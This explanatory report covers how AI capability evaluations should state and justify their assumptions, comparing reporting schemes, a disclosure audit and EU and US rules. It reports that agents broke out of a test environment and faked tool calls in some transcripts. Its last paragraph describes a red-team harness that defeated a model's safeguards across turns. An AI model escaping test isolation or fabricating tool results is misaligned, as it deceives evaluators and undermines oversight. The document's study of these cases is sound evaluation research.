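Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. Regulators could stop development and some deployments if tests reveal unacceptable danger or the experts find the justification inadequate. For high-risk systems, the experts would have to judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". Developers should keep running evaluations whose assumptions they can't justify, but not use the results to argue that a system is safe.

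Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, which is the biggest difficulty with their proposal. Applied strictly, the rule would immediately stop much of the work on high-risk systems. They accept that development should halt when the assumptions can't be justified. Their critics can answer that a standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and that a ban has drawbacks too. The two sides disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. A middle course would require more confidence as the possible harm grows. It would also let a developer who can't show that a capability is absent assume that it is present and rely on safeguards.

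Publishing a detailed account of threats and elicitation methods may also help attackers, who could use parts of it as instructions. Barnett and Thiergart would allow developers to withhold what is unsafe to release. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose that developers who withhold sensitive details show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Readers then have to trust the independent body, but they no longer depend on the developer alone.

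The other common objection is that reporting takes too much effort. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) observes that forms and checklists duplicate work and that few developers have adopted them. It proposes software that assembles most of the record from published information. That reduces the effort of reporting but does little about the greater effort of running the experiments that would justify an assumption. Developers could reasonably limit those experiments to evaluations that inform important decisions.

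### What the reporting schemes ask for

Four recent schemes tell evaluators what to publish with a score. They overlap on elicitation but differ in how much they ask about contamination.

| Scheme | What the record describes | Elicitation and budget | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | A chemical or biological benchmark result in a developer's model report | Model version, safeguards, prompts, tools, harness, sampling settings, resource limits | No criterion |
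| Evaluation Cards | A result combined with data on the benchmark and model | Temperature and token limit, plus harness, plan and limits for agents | Part of the wider framework, before the test is run |
| OpenAI's recommended contents | An outside evaluator's report | Harness, reasoning setting, tools, turns, tokens, attempts, time, cost | How evaluators looked for it and how confirmed cases changed the score |
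| *Benchmark Contamination* form | One published score | Harness and its version, budget, number of attempts, how attempts were combined | A separate status for each of five routes |

STREAM is the most useful of the four for a claim that a model cannot do something. It asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered that in advance. A developer who publishes a threshold before testing can't change it after seeing the score without readers being able to tell. STREAM also asks whether safeguards were active, because readers could otherwise mistake a refusal for an inability to answer.

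OpenAI's list covers the claim, the tested system and the checks on validity, but it has no fixed format, so two evaluators could follow it and publish reports that are hard to compare. The *Benchmark Contamination* form has a format that software can check. It also includes scores on subgroups of items and whether others can generate new items, but it doesn't cover statistical uncertainty, which is covered by schemes such as STREAM. A developer could attach both OpenAI's list and the form to the same score, which would cover most of the assumptions a reader needs to check.

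### An audit of 38 documents

*Benchmark Contamination* reports an audit of disclosure in 12 system cards, 19 benchmark papers and 7 reports by outside evaluators. Two coders examined the first capability score in each document's main text. They recorded whether the document fully reported each item of information, mentioned it without enough detail, or left it out.

Five of the 38 documents (13%) fully reported the elicitation budget. Another 79% mentioned something about elicitation, so the usual problem was missing detail. Two documents (5%) fully reported controls on direct contamination, which is the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. No document covered all five routes. Controls on answers found during the test applied to only 21 documents, and one of those reported them fully.

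None of the 12 system cards fully reported the elicitation budget, although developers often cite these documents when they explain a release. The audit's method may partly explain this result, because it counted only the first score in each card. A system card covers dozens of evaluations, and the first score is often for an ordinary benchmark. If the card described a test of dangerous capabilities more carefully on a later page, the audit would not have counted it.

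The coders often disagreed. The audit measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The two coders' observed agreement averaged 0.759 over the eight variables, but chance alone would have produced 0.693, so κ is only about 0.21. When one coder recoded five documents, the new codes matched the originals with a κ of 0.84. Some κ values were low because nearly every document omitted the information, which makes chance agreement high. But for elicitation, the coders disagreed about what counts as an identified harness, and one gave credit for it in 11 documents where the other did not.

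A member of the design team settled the disputed entries after the agreement figures were final. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding that full disclosure was rare. An earlier comparison, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, checked three developers' reports against STREAM but did not measure whether a second reader would have agreed.

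Reuel and colleagues found similar gaps in a much larger collection of about 100,000 published results. At least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Their software builds the collection from leaderboards and databases, so some of the missing settings may appear in reports it didn't capture. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases.

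### Why "unknown" is a useful answer

An evaluator who tests a commercial model usually can't search its training data. If a form accepts only "controlled" or "not controlled", an honest evaluator may leave the field blank, but a blank could also mean that the evaluator never considered the problem. *Benchmark Contamination* therefore allows "unknown" and asks for one of three reasons: nobody in the evaluator's position could find out, the evaluator could have checked but didn't, or the evaluator knows but can't disclose it.

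Readers who know why an assumption is unverified can see who could fill the gap. If outsiders can't verify a training cutoff, only the developer can provide better evidence. An evaluator who writes "unknown" for whether the model looked up answers usually has the transcripts and could read them to find out.

One worked example is a clinical genomics test of the kind described earlier. Its makers kept the answers private, so the entry for direct contamination is "controlled", but they wrote the items from public case reports, so the entry for source documents is "not controlled". The entry for training cutoffs is "unknown". The evaluator claimed to have controlled answer lookup by switching off the network and reading transcripts, but had not monitored whether the isolation held, so under the form's rules that entry is "unknown" too.

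A completed form only records the claims of the person who filled it in. *Benchmark Contamination* acknowledges that disclosure makes missing claims easy to notice but can't prevent false ones. It also warns that an evaluator can write "controlled" in any of the five fields without evidence.

An evaluator can report assumptions honestly and still be wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, two METR staff and a Redwood Research contractor investigated. They estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts they examined contained tool calls the agents had deliberately faked. The fakes they found were small and easy to spot, but an evaluator who relied on those transcripts could have sincerely reported a clean run, so the form records monitoring of the isolation separately.

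### What official texts require

In the European Union, the binding duties come from the AI Act. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published a Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A developer that doesn't follow the Code has to show in some other way that it meets the law.

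The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers only providers of models with "systemic risk", the EU AI Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. It recognises that these providers will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This puts the burden of proof on a provider who wants to use a less advanced method.

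The Code's requirement on elicitation is more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), providers who sign must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The effort must match what potential misusers could do and how the provider expects people to use the model. For example, providers can adjust the compute budget, tools, harness and prompts, and fine-tune the model. Barnett and Thiergart's standard for misuse also compares the evaluator's effort with the attacker's.

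American guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to a comment from Princeton researchers, the draft's first two practices ask evaluators to define a clear objective and then select benchmarks that meet it. Kane's procedure for checking an interpretation of a score has to start the same way.

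NAAIMES (2026), a July document from an international network of government AI institutes, refers evaluators to the same NIST draft for advice on testing agents. NAAIMES does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all its practices and still draw too broad a conclusion from the score.

A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, uses results from 22 AI models to show how statistical models can estimate the uncertainty of a benchmark score more precisely. That uncertainty is ε in the earlier formula, not L or W. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another draft, AI 200-2, which sets out four stages for building an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

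### When an assumption fails

An evaluator who discovers a fault before publication has several options, and some of them can be combined.

| Response | When it makes sense | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the affected items | The evaluator can fix the fault and still has access to the model | Other faults may remain |
| Rescore the existing runs | Transcripts show which results were not genuine | What the model would have done without the fault |
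| Report a bound | The evaluator knows which way the score errs | The bound may be too loose to settle anything |
| Narrow the claim | The score still supports a smaller conclusion | The original question |
| Retire the test | Faults affect too many items to repair | How new models compare with old ones |
| Act with precaution | A decision can't wait and a mistake could cause grave harm | Whether the model has the capability |

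The right response to a fault in an evaluation depends on the claim being made as well as the fault. Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model cannot carry out a network attack, then learns that some of the test answers had leaked. If the model failed even with that help, rescoring the runs would change the model's score but not the decision.

If the developer instead learns that the harness kept crashing, the evaluator has to fix it and rerun the test, or restrict the claim to the tested setup. The restricted claim may be accurate but useless to whoever decides on the release, because attackers can use a harness that doesn't crash.

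Evaluators should also decide how to treat faults before they see whether correcting them raises or lowers the score. Otherwise they may look for faults only in results they don't want. A developer who hopes to show that a model is safe has a motive to investigate its surprising successes and accept its failures, while one advertising a coding model has a motive to do the reverse.

Precaution means acting as if the model has the capability until better evidence shows that it doesn't. A simple calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the model has the capability, H the expected harm from releasing a capable model without extra safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the harm completely, they are worth their cost when

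p × H > C

If H is 100 times C, a developer should add the safeguards whenever p is above 1%. In the earlier example, p was still slightly above 1% even after a test that would catch the capability 95% of the time. Estimates of H are usually rough, but the formula shows why a developer can reasonably protect against a capability that a model probably lacks.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 protections, which concern help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for these protections, but it could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had for earlier models. A developer who publishes a model's parameters can rely less on such precautions, because users can remove safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

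Under a precautionary approach, developers claim that a model's safeguards work instead of claiming that it lacks a capability, and this claim needs testing just as thoroughly. According to OpenAI's playbook, AISI's experts found one attack pattern that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex to build a harness that kept the pattern in place across turns, even after the safeguards blocked a request. Testers who tried only simple prompts could have concluded that the safeguards worked.
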